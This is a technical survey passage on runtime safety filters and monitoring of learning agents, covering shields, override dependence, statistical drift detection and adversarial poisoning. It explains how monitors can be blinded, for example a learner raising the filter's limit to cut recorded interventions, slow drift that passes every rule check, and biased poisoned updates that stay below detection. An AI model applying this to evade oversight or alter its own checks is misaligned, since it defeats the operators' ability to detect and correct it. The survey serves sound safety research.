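Suppose the car can change only its sideways speed, by at most 0.1 per step, and there is no wind. The backup is full braking. The car is at 0.1, moving outwards at 0.3, and the policy's action would keep that speed. This would move the car to 0.4, from which braking would stop it at 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the shield allows the action. At the next step, the same action would move the car to 0.7, from which braking would stop it only at 1.3. The shield therefore brakes instead, and the car stops at 1.0.

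One simulation isn't enough when disturbances are random, so Li and Bastani simulate many runs of the backup policy and draw a box around the states at each future step. Every box must fit inside the safe region, and the last must also fit inside the resting set. They tested this on a cart balancing a pole and on two kinds of particle steering past obstacles, with 150 runs each. No shielded run was unsafe, while the unshielded policies often failed. In the hardest task, the shield lowered the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

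Their guarantee is weaker than these results. It covers one step at a time, because a large enough disturbance could eventually defeat any controller. They estimated the boxes from 1,500 simulated runs, and with four coordinates their formula guarantees only that the chance of leaving a given box is at most about 15%. To save time, they computed the boxes from a single starting state and reused them elsewhere, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. The 150 safe runs alone put the failure rate in each task below about 2%, with 95% confidence.

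### What the guarantee requires

A monitor's guarantees hold only if the specification and the model behind it are correct. The filter's limit of 0.9 assumes that the wind moves the car by at most 0.1, so a gust of 0.15 could take a car that obeys the filter to 1.05. The water-tank game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so the shield's guarantee ends as soon as the real tank departs from the model.

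The monitor also needs accurate and timely observations. Suppose the filter receives each position one step late and the gain is zero. A car at 0.9 needs no correction, and the wind moves it to 1.0. The filter still has the reading of 0.9, so it again makes no correction, and the wind can move the car to 1.1. The calculation takes time too. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) timed a filter that coordinates a team of robots at 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time available for each decision.

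A monitor can keep the agent safe only if a safe action is still available. If the car could steer by at most 0.05 per step, it could not make the 0.06 correction it needs at 0.96. In the robot experiments by Gadipudi and colleagues, a robot that controls its acceleration can be coasting towards an obstacle when no acceleration meets the filter's constraints. The filter then relaxes the constraints, at a penalty, so that the calculation still returns an acceleration, but that acceleration may not be safe.

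Finally, the learning process must not be able to change the monitor. The water tank's shield meets this condition because the software computes it beforehand from the rules and the model alone. The condition matters more when training penalises interventions, as it does in many methods, because anything that stops the monitor from intervening then raises the reward. If the learner could raise the filter's limit from 0.9 to 0.92, the filter would let the car at 0.96 continue with its correction of −0.048. The record would show one fewer intervention, but the wind could push the car out of its lane.

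### Whether agents come to depend on the override

A policy trained only with a filter may never learn to act safely without one. At 0.96, the filter replaces proposed actions of −0.048, 0 and +0.5 with the same action, −0.06. All three proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner gets no signal to favour the least dangerous. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

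Hamilton and colleagues studied dependence on the override by training 880 agents, ten for each combination of settings. The agents balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The override either switched to a backup controller or made the smallest sufficient correction, and it used either a predefined safe set or a simulation of the backup. Half of the study used PPO and the other half used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience as well as new data. Each final policy ran 100 times with the override and 100 times without it.

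These are the results for PPO agents that trained with a simulated backup and a switch:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with override | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

They conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the override, that this depends partly on chance differences between training runs, and that a penalty makes it less likely. Agents trained without an override but with a penalty for each violation were consistently among the best. This approach is suitable only where unsafe actions during training do no harm, as in a simulator.

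Another way to teach the agent is to record the corrected action as if the policy had chosen it. This mostly failed with PPO. On the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the override, which intervened about 28 times per run, but lasted 65 steps on average without it.

More recent experiments found even stronger dependence. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

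| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than one trained with no protection. The penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement in success without the filter. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training.

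The penalty was less effective for teams. Gadipudi and colleagues applied the same combination to three robots that control their acceleration, which collided in 23% to 67% of episodes once the filter was off. They argue that this is partly due to aliasing and partly because the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to escape one.

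The paper's own method learns from the robots' experience using only the actions they executed. It also creates artificial near-collision states, uses the filter to compute the right action in each, and trains the policy to imitate those actions. The table shows how often episodes included a collision after the filter was removed. All policies were trained with teams of three robots.

| Training | Three robots | Sixteen robots |
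|---|---|---|
| SAC with a filter | 98% | 100% |
| Executed actions only | 8% | 100% |
| Executed actions and imitation | 0% | 7% |

All of the robots trained with SAC reached their goals in the three-robot test, so a developer who measured only task success would have missed the collisions.

A policy's dependence on a safety filter matters less if the filter is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can ignore safety during training and still reach the best performance the safety constraints allow, as long as the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* trains policies to cooperate with the filter, so the same filter must be used in operation. These results answer the worry that a filter limits performance, but the whole system's safety then depends on the filter.

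### The intervention rate as a record of drift

A permanent filter can hide the decay of the policy behind it. If learning lowers the steering gain k to zero, the policy no longer steers, but the filter still keeps the car in its lane, so the car's safety record is as clean as it was at k = 0.5. If the filter then fails while the car is in the middle of the lane, random wind pushes the car out after about 300 steps on average.

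One reply is that an operator can detect the decay from the shield's interventions, because the logs contain both the proposed and the executed action and the operator can count how often they differ. The count can also show improvement. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter made heavy corrections to a simulated drifting car early in training and fewer as the policy improved.

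Data from Hamilton and colleagues support this argument, although the researchers don't make it themselves. For two-dimensional docking with PPO and a safe set given in advance, one can compare the share of steps on which the override intervened when it was on to the share of steps that broke a speed limit when it was off.

| Training | Interventions, override on | Violations, override off |
|---|---|---|
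| No override, no penalty | 60% | 51% |
| No override, penalty | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| Override, no penalty | 69% | 67% |
| Override, penalty | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Override, corrected actions | 100% | 100% |

The intervention rate was a much better warning than task success. Agents trained with the override but no penalty docked 85% of the time with the override on and 83% with it off, but with it off they broke a speed limit in two thirds of their steps.

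With SAC, the intervention rate ranked the policies in nearly the same order as the violation rate but understated the danger. For agents trained with the override and no penalty, the intervention rate was 16% and the violation rate was 62%. An override changes which states the agent visits, so the intervention rate can't be used to estimate what would happen without the override.

The override rate can also rise too late. In the steering example, the filter never acts inside the lane while the gain k is at least 0.1, so the first forty updates do not affect the count. The margin at the edge of the lane is a better early warning. It is 0.9 minus the value of |x + u| that the policy would produce at x = 1, which equals k − 0.1 and so falls by 0.01 with every update.

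| Gain k | Margin at the edge | Steps with an intervention, random wind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | None |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | Fewer than one in a million |
| 0.00 | −0.10 | About 4% |

The count depends on the wind as well as the policy. At k = 0.05, a steady wind at full strength pushes the car close to the edge of the lane, where the filter has to act at every step. An operator who saw only the count could not tell whether a change in it came from the policy or the wind.

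To separate the two, the operator can run each new policy on a fixed set of recorded or simulated states, without executing its actions, and log the margin in each state. Gadipudi and colleagues use a related measure, the amount by which the policy's own action violates the filter's constraint. For robots that set their velocity directly and start inside the filter's safe set, they prove that if this amount never exceeds ν, the unfiltered robots can cross the set's boundary by at most ν/α, however long they run, where α is the decay rate in the barrier condition. Across 75 trained policies, smaller violations were associated with fewer collisions. This measure stays at zero until a policy violates the constraint, whereas the margin shrinks as a safe policy approaches the limit.

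## Statistical detection of gradual drift

A count of violations or interventions varies by chance even when the policy stays the same, so an operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. An acceptance test before an update applies such a rule once, to a sample of fixed size, but a monitor on a running agent has to apply one at every action, and a policy change can begin at any time.

### False alarms and delay

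Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its actions, and learning raises the rate to 2%. The classic detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence for 2% over 1%:

- Each violation adds ln(0.02/0.01) ≈ 0.693.
- Each action without a violation subtracts ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 0.0102.
- A score below zero goes back to zero.
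- The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

While the violation rate is 1%, the score tends to fall, so it stays near zero. At 2%, it rises by an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 ≈ 0.0039 per action, which is the KL divergence between the new rate and the old one. A threshold of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 guarantees an average of at most one false alarm per 10,000 actions. The score then takes about 9.2/0.0039 ≈ 2,400 actions to reach the threshold, during which the agent commits about 48 violations, compared with 24 at the old rate.

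The guarantee is very conservative. In this example, a threshold of 9.2 would produce less than one false alarm per three million actions. An operator who simulates the detector and lowers the threshold to about 3.4 gets the intended rate of one per 10,000, and the delay falls to about 700 actions.

Fewer false alarms cost little extra delay, because the guaranteed threshold depends only on the logarithm of the interval between them. Going from one in 10,000 to one in a million lengthens the delay from 2,400 to 3,500 actions. The size of the change matters far more. These are the delays for a threshold of 9.2 and a detector tuned to the new rate:

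| Rate rises from 1% to | Actions until the alarm | Extra violations by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 6 |
| 5% | 220 | 9 |
| 2% | 2,400 | 24 |
| 1.5% | 8,400 | 42 |
| 1.1% | 190,000 | 190 |

A small change does less harm per action than a large one, but more harm in total before the alarm. The operator also has to guess the new rate in advance. A detector tuned for 2% would take several times as long to flag a rise to 1.1% as one tuned for 1.1%.

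### Why slow drift is harder to detect

Small updates are preferable under the theorems on slow change, but they give a detector less evidence of drift. Suppose the violation rate climbs steadily from 1%, by one percentage point per 100,000 actions. The evidence from each action grows with the square of the rate's excess over 1%, so the total after t actions grows with r²t³, where r is the speed of the climb.

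Even a detector given the climb's start time and shape would need about 39,000 actions to collect 9.2 units of evidence. By then the violation rate is 1.4% and the agent has committed about 75 extra violations. If the climb is a thousand times slower, detection takes about a hundred times as long. The violation rate has then reached only 1.04%, but the agent has committed about 700 extra violations.

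Detectors that compare recent behaviour with slightly older behaviour do even worse. With the faster climb, the latest 1,000 actions contain on average 0.1 more violations than the 1,000 before them, while chance alone typically produces a difference of four or five. Waiting longer doesn't help because the older window moves along with the drift, so a detector for slow drift needs a fixed reference.

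The choice of what to measure can matter more than the choice of test. With random wind, the steering car almost never leaves its lane even at k = 0.09, so counting departures would reveal nothing. But an operator who logs each position x and correction u can calculate the gain from a single step as −u/x.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If an operator repeats a 5% test after every action and stops at the first positive result, they are certain to get a false alarm eventually, even if nothing changes. Anytime-valid tests remove this problem and are easiest to understand as bets.

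An operator can test the claim that the violation rate is at most 1% by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim. Each violation doubles the gambler's wealth, and every other action multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. At a rate of exactly 1% the game is fair, since 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99 = 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units in a fair or losing game is at most δ. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every action and reject the claim when it reaches 20 units. The chance of ever rejecting the claim when it is true is at most 5%, however long the agent runs.

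Statisticians call this wealth an e-process. If the rate is 2% from the start, the e-process reaches 20 after about 770 actions. Its logarithm is the CUSUM score without the resets to zero, so it can fall far below zero and delay detection. If the agent first runs for 10,000 actions at 1%, the logarithm falls to about −31, and a later rise to 2% takes about 8,700 actions to detect. CUSUM avoids this delay but will eventually give a false alarm. A compromise is to start a new e-process from time to time and give each one a share of the error budget.

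A confidence sequence serves the same purpose for estimates. It is a series of ranges, one for each step, with a stated probability that all of the ranges contain the true value.

### Conformal selective acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies e-processes to language models that an organisation keeps training after installation. Its example is a hospital that updates its question-answering model every week. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines.

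The model answers each question five times, and its confidence score is the share of answers that agree. The system releases an answer only if this score meets a threshold. To choose the threshold, the method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 candidates. It treats each candidate as unsafe until there is enough evidence that it is safe, then uses the most permissive one that has passed.

The bets therefore run in the opposite direction from the gambler's. With a 5% limit and a stake of 0.5, each answer that passes the check multiplies the wealth by 1.025, and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. If exactly 5% of answers fail, the game is fair. When 15 thresholds share an overall 5% chance of error, the wealth must reach about 490, which takes about 250 passes in a row. Each failure cancels about 26 passes.

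Certification takes longer when the true failure rate is closer to the limit. With the best possible stake, certifying a threshold takes about 510 answers if its true failure rate is 2% and about 5,500 if it is 4%. Khosravi and Huo prove that the time grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true failure rate and the limit, and that no test can improve on this relationship.

The method allows updates between rounds, provided each round's policy and score are fixed before its outcome is known. But the theorem also requires a limit on how much the risk at each threshold drifts between restarts of the test, so that evidence about last week's model stays relevant this week. This limit is another variation budget, applied to risk. The proven limit on failures is 5% plus an allowance for this drift and a further allowance that shrinks as the system releases more answers.

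In tests on eight sets of questions, none of 480 streams exceeded its limit. Khosravi and Huo also ran five live experiments, fine-tuning the model after each batch of 100 questions, for 10,300 questions in all. There were no violations in 100 replications, and the system released at least half of the answers. However, the replications were reshuffled versions of the five original streams, and shuffling removes much of any gradual drift because it mixes early and late answers.

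They also arranged questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders. Again no stream exceeded its limit, but in nine of the 16 cases the system released nothing, contrary to the abstract's claim that the method releases answers in every case.

The method is useful mainly when the check comes too late to block an answer. If the hospital can run the check before releasing answers, it can withhold any that fail.

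### Certificates for self-evolving agents

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) considers an agent that edits its own prompts, tools and working limits around a frozen language model. To judge an edit, the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the improvement. It then subtracts a correction for how the edit changes the agent's future data. The system accepts the edit if the result is no worse than a small tolerated loss, and otherwise keeps the old version.

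To cover an unlimited number of edits, the system gives later edits smaller and smaller shares of a fixed error budget, as in a long series of acceptance tests. Small mistakes in the formula for these shares can invalidate the guarantee. Sengupta notes that one natural-looking formula would produce shares totalling about 1.69 times the budget.

The experiments provide little evidence about this gate. When Sengupta tested it alone, it accepted no edits. The full system ran without it because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while all the other components together took about seven. The full system fixed 34 of 52 software bugs, against 29 for a control with every algorithm off. But the run with the gate alone fixed 36, and Sengupta reports that its configuration was the same as the control's. Chance can therefore produce a difference of seven bugs, which is more than the full system's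 apparent gain of five.

Sengupta takes each statistical tool from published work and leaves open whether its guarantees still hold when the agent generates its own data. For example, the correction for changed data depends on how strongly the agent's policy affects the data it later encounters. That sensitivity is a setting in the system, and no guarantee covers the value chosen.

### The drift-to-action controller

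Once a detector raises an alarm, somebody has to choose a response. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice for image classifiers whose inputs change over time. The controller uses unlabelled data to estimate what kind of drift is happening. It also requests correct labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an anytime-valid upper bound on the error rate.

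If the bound is at most 20%, the controller continues normally or makes a cheap correction. If the bound is higher, it hands cases to a person and schedules a return to an earlier model or a full retraining. The experiments compare this controller with a version that makes the same kinds of choices without the certificate:

| Stream | Violations with certificate | Violations without | Cost with certificate | Cost without |
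|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tissue images | 0 | 7 | 24.6 | 18.7 |
| Pictures in several styles | 1 | 11 | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| Artificial drift | 0 | 8 | 21.2 | 16.8 |

A violation here is a time step at which the error rate exceeds 20%, not a single mistake or harmful action. A model with a constant 19% error rate therefore has no violations. When the controller hands cases over, the error rate covers only the cases the model still answers. Handing over difficult cases lowers the number of violations even if the model doesn't improve, and the main results don't include the share of cases handed over.

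The certificate also needs many labels. At step 1,000, with an overall error chance of 5%, the paper's formula gives a bound of 37% from 100 labels with no errors. Lowering the bound to 20% takes about 370 labels with no errors. Each label adds 0.05 units of cost, so the controller's entire cost on the hospital images is equivalent to fewer than 500 labels. With so few, the formula could rarely have certified the model late in a long stream, and handing cases over may explain much of the low count.

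The proof uses the same tools as the acceptance tests: Hoeffding's inequality and a decreasing sequence of error probabilities. Labels arrive 50 steps late in the experiments, so the certified window ends 50 steps in the past. If the model deteriorates abruptly, the certificate cannot reflect this until the first labels from after the change arrive.

### What a rule enforcer's signals can reveal

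Labels take considerable work to produce, whereas a system that enforces rules already records violations. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) argues that an operator cannot tell from these records whether an agent still behaves as it did when the operator approved it.

In the formal version, A₀ is the set of action sequences that match the reference at admission. The enforcer's signal g is 1 if a sequence contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Fernandez assumes "local observability", meaning the enforcer checks each action separately against fixed rules. The non-identifiability theorem states that, under this assumption, no function of g can determine whether a sequence belongs to A₀.

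If a sequence inside A₀ and one outside it both have g = 0, nothing calculated from g can separate them. Suppose the reference requires at least 70% of an agent's tool calls to be low-risk, and the enforcer blocks only forbidden tools. An agent that makes 75% low-risk calls meets the requirement and one that makes 15% does not, but both can have g = 0 if neither calls a forbidden tool.

The theorem's stated conditions on the reference set A₀ are weaker than this argument needs. They require only that A₀ contain some sequences and exclude others. But if the reference is "never use a forbidden tool", g determines membership exactly, unless the paper's requirement that the checks be independent of A₀ rules this case out. The proof constructs the second sequence by replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones, but the result need not stay outside A₀ as claimed. For example, if 60% of calls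 are low-risk and the other 40% are forbidden, replacing the forbidden calls with mostly low-risk ones can bring the sequence into A₀.

A sound version of the theorem would assume directly that some acceptable sequence and some unacceptable one both pass every check. The proof would then take one line, and the theorem would still imply in practice that a clean record is weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. For example, the steering filter never intervenes while the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

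Fernandez also says that every practical enforcement system known to the author checks actions one at a time. The water tank shield is a counterexample, because it tracks how long the valve has kept its setting. An enforcer with memory can check some properties of whole sequences, but it would still miss any property its rules leave out.

### The measurement layer

Fernandez's remedy is to record the agent's behaviour at admission, freeze that record and measure the distance from it. The score is a weighted sum:

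- 40% is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current and original frequencies of tool use. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- 35% is the average risk rating of the tools the agent uses.
- 25% is the change in how many levels deep the agent delegates its tasks.

The second part measures risk, not change, and contributes about 0.08 even with the original mix of tools, against an alarm threshold of 0.20. In one example, 50 steps from admission scored 0.154 and 50 steps after the drift scored 0.217, so most of the 0.217 was present before any drift.

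In the main simulation, the share of low-risk tool calls fell gradually from 75% to 15%. The score reached the alarm threshold of 0.20 at step 256 of a 300-step run and at step 794 of a 1,000-step run, so the slower drift took more than three times as long to detect. If the shift was spread over the whole run each time, as these results suggest, about four fifths of it had happened before the alarm in both cases.

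In the simulation, a detector that used the agent's own recent history as its reference peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the drifted behaviour entered that history. Freezing the reference avoids this, provided no attacker has corrupted it.

The enforcer recorded no violations in any experiment, but in the main simulations it could not have recorded any, because the agent had no forbidden tools to use. Another test used the agent framework LangGraph but replaced the language model with a program that picked tools at preset frequencies. The results include detection delays but no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot judge whether a threshold of 0.20 is a good compromise.

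*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes *RiskGate*, a system that sets its KL-based alarms by simulating false-alarm rates and divides the allowed rate among the quantities it monitors. The paper leaves a quantitative evaluation to later work.

Frozen references are also harder to use with learning agents, because useful learning changes behaviour too. An agent's action frequencies can move away from the reference because it has found a better tool for a task or because it has become careless. An agent can also keep the same frequencies while reading the wrong files. Operators can use the distance from the reference to detect a change, but they still have to find out whether it matters.

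### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines drift measurement with automatic correction. A contract lists conditions for starting a task, rules about states and actions, and recovery procedures. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as a ban on revealing personal data, but it may break a soft rule, such as one about professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps.

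The drift theorem states that if the contract's recovery rate γ exceeds the natural drift rate α, the average drift settles at α/γ, which is below 1. It assumes that drift D follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where dW is random noise and σ is its strength. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that noise disturbs and a steady force pulls back. On average the noise cancels, so D stops changing when α = γD, which gives D = α/γ. The theorem therefore derives the size of the average drift from an assumption that something always pulls the agent back, in proportion to how far it has strayed.

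That assumption is doubtful for the kind of drift Fernandez describes. Bhardwaj measures D in the theorem as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's actions and a reference, but the recovery steps start only when the agent breaks a soft rule. If its actions shift without breaking any rule, nothing corrects them and γ is effectively zero. Nothing corrects the drift in the steering example either, since the reward lowers the gain at every update.

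A guarantee that the average drift stays below 1 is also uninformative here, because the divergence can never exceed 1. With α = 0.09 and γ = 0.10, the theorem's condition holds and the average drift is 0.9, close to the largest possible value. A useful guarantee needs a much larger γ. Bhardwaj gives a formula for choosing γ to keep drift below a given limit with high probability, but it relies on the same equation and on knowing α and σ.

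The theorem covers drift within a session, as a conversation or task grows longer and the model's weights stay fixed. Correcting an agent's tone in one session doesn't undo a change that training has made to its weights. If learning changes the policy between sessions, α may change too, and the theorem doesn't bound its new value.

Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models from six vendors. Agents with contracts detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. But agents without contracts have no monitor to detect violations, so this comparison shows that the monitor finds violations, not that the agents committed fewer. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, although the definition allows no violations of those rules. The strongest models recovered from every soft violation, but others recovered as little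 as 17% of the time. Measured average drift stayed below 0.27, far below the theorem's limit of 1, but this result covers only the models, tasks and sessions tested.

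## Adversarial disturbances and slow poisoning

An attacker can interfere with a learning agent's state, its observations, or the data and rewards it learns from. A push on the state moves the car itself, as wind does. A false observation makes the policy respond to the wrong position. Corrupted data or rewards change what the agent learns. If the policy is sound, the effects of pushes and false observations fade once the attack stops, but a corrupted policy stays corrupted until further learning or an operator changes it back.

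### Random and worst-case pushes

Suppose learning has lowered the steering gain to k = 0.05. If the wind is random, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and independent from step to step, the car's position has a standard deviation of about 0.185. The chance that the car is outside the lane at any given step is below one in ten million, so it would almost certainly stay in the lane throughout a test of 100,000 steps. A steady push of 0.1 is no stronger than the strongest gusts in that test, but, as in the reachability analysis, it pushes the car out of the lane at step 14 and on towards a position of 2.

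Random pushes mostly cancel, and an attacker's pushes don't have to. The difference matters more when the steering is weak, because the effect of each push then lasts longer:

| Gain k | Standard deviation, random wind | Furthest from the middle, worst wind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.132 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.185 | 2.0 | 11 |

Tests in random wind therefore become more misleading as learning lowers the gain. Even without an attacker, any steady crosswind above 0.05 would eventually push this car out.

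Robust invariant sets and the game form of reachability cover every sequence of pushes up to an assumed limit. If the wind exceeds that limit, the guarantee can fail even though the policy hasn't changed. The smallest safe gain is 0.1 when the limit is 0.1, and 0.2 when the limit is 0.2. A policy with gain k = 0.15 is therefore safe under the first limit, with a band of 0.67, but not under the second, where its band is 1.33. A short excess may do no harm, since a car starting from the edge of the old band stays in the lane for four steps of wind at 0.2 and can leave it at the fifth.

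The quadcopter of Herbert and colleagues estimated its disturbance limits from its own measurements. That is reasonable for weather, but an attacker can stay quiet while the agent is measuring, so the limit for an attacker has to come from what the attacker can physically do.

### False observations

If the sensor reading is wrong by e, the steering correction is −k(x + e), and the car moves to (1 − k)x − ke + w. An error of size e therefore acts like an extra push of size ke. For a gain between 0 and 1 and errors of at most ε, the invariant band widens from 0.1/k to 0.1/k + ε. At k = 0.5, errors of up to 0.3 widen it from 0.2 to 0.5, which is still safe.

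A runtime filter that uses the same sensor is also vulnerable, so it must lower its limit from 0.9 to 0.9 − ε, or it will approve corrections that leave the car too close to the edge. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies this kind of problem in small drones with degraded satellite positions, and proposes runtime filtering as a complement to, or substitute for, robust training.

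The steering policy responds in proportion to the error, but a neural network may switch to a completely different action after a tiny change in its input. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the usual model of an attack on the input, in which the agent acts on a false state chosen from a set around the true one, while the environment continues from the true state.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, compared random observation errors with adversarially chosen ones of the same maximum size. In their test, an agent crosses a square five units wide in steps of 0.5, and each coordinate it observes can be off by up to 0.25. The standard agent takes the action with the highest learned value at the observed position. The cautious agent tracks every position consistent with its observations and actions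 so far, and takes the action with the highest worst-case value over those positions. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs.

| Observations | Standard agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Random errors | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Errors from a standard gradient attack | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Errors from a search matched to the agent | −20.8 | 2.0 |
| Errors from an attacker trained against the agent | −18.1 | 1.3 |

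Neither random errors nor an off-the-shelf attack harmed the standard agent, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have called it robust. Most of the cautious agent's protection came from its rule for choosing actions rather than its training. When Venkatesh and colleagues kept its learned values but let it choose actions in the standard way, it did worse under both matched attacks in all five runs.

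Caution can greatly reduce an agent's reward. In a version with 25 squares, where a reading could be wrong by one whole square, the cautious agent averaged a reward of −687 without any attack, compared with 7 for the standard agent. It wandered until the time limit in about 70% of episodes. The method also relies on a known limit on the errors and, in the continuous version, on an exact model of the agent's motion.

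### Bounds on the damage from false observations

An agent with false observations behaves like an agent with a different policy, because in each true state it acts as the original policy would in the false one. The bounds on policy change from earlier therefore apply. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the attack lowers the expected discounted reward by at most

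2R/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation between the original and attacked policies),

where R is the largest reward or penalty at one step. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the multiplier is 20,000. The loss can't exceed 200 in any case, so the bound is useless once the average total variation passes 0.01.

A bound of this kind is more useful as a training target. One method estimates the loss from such a bound and increases the weight on robustness whenever the estimate exceeds a tolerance. Each method was tested against 2,328 trained attackers on each of three simulated robots, while some earlier studies used as few as 30 attackers. The table compares an older method, which gives robustness a fixed weight, with the best of the new methods.

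| Robot | Older method, normal | Older method, worst attack | Best new method, normal | Best new method, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

On Walker2d, the older method produced the better robot in normal conditions, but that robot was nearly useless under attack. Even the best method lost 43% of its reward on Hopper. These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each method, Andam and colleagues reported the trained agent that did best under attack. Their algorithm also drops some terms of the bound to keep training practical, so the results are evidence of robustness but do not guarantee it.

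Smoothing does give certificates. The agent adds random noise to every observation before acting, which makes a small false shift hard to distinguish from the noise. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the fact that if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a shift of size δ changes the distribution of what the agent sees by a total variation of

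2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.10. If the agent completes 90% of its episodes safely with the noise alone, one such false reading can lower that to 80% at worst.

Repeated false readings add up, though less than proportionally. For a sequence of shifts, δ is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a shift of 0.05 at each of 100 steps gives a δ of 0.5, and the loss can reach 79 percentage points. Li, Panda and Xiang assume in their derivation that the attacker falsifies only the first observation. They say that *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supports this assumption by proving that an attacker with a fixed total budget gains nothing by spreading it over the episode.

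In the games Pong and CartPole, *Policy Smoothing* found that the minimum score certified for the smoothed agent under any attack within the budget was higher than the score of an undefended agent under attack. More noise makes an agent more robust, but *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that too much lowers its reward. A related method, *CROP* (2021), can also certify single decisions by calculating how large an error in an observation can be before the action might change.

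Li, Panda and Xiang found that training an agent to avoid risk usually raised its certified reward, up to a point. In one test the agent decides when to repair a deteriorating machine. A risk-averse agent repairs it earlier, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision. An extremely risk-averse agent repairs too early and too often, and its certified reward falls.

Like other certificates for a single policy, these need renewing after each update.

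### Why small updates do not stop a patient attacker

Suppose each update changes the steering gain by 0.001. If the directions are random, 10,000 updates typically move the gain by √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The same number of updates in one direction moves it by 10. If every update lowers the gain, it falls from 0.5 to the last safe value, 0.1, after 400 updates.

The attacker doesn't need to control every update. If 52% of the updates lower the gain and 48% raise it, 10,000 updates lower it by 0.4 on average, again taking it from 0.5 to 0.1. Over any 100 updates, this bias shifts the gain by 0.004, while chance alone typically shifts it by 0.01. An attacker might create this bias by making gentle steering look slightly more rewarding than it is.

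Suppose each batch of data gives a target value for the gain k, and the learner moves k 1% of the way towards that target. Clean batches give a target of 0.5, but one batch in five is corrupt and gives −1.5. The gain then settles around 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.1 and spends about half its time below the last safe value. No update along the way changes k by more than 0.02. As with ordinary drift, slower learning would only delay the damage.

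Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a general version of this for models that learn one task after another. At each task, the learner minimises its error plus a penalty on the distance from its previous parameters, which is a soft variation budget. They ask whether the learner's error still tends to zero as the number of tasks grows.

| Tasks attacked | Size of each corruption | Effect on the average | Result |
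|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Shifts it | No guarantee |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Shifts it or not | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Shifts it or not | Error tends to zero with rollback |
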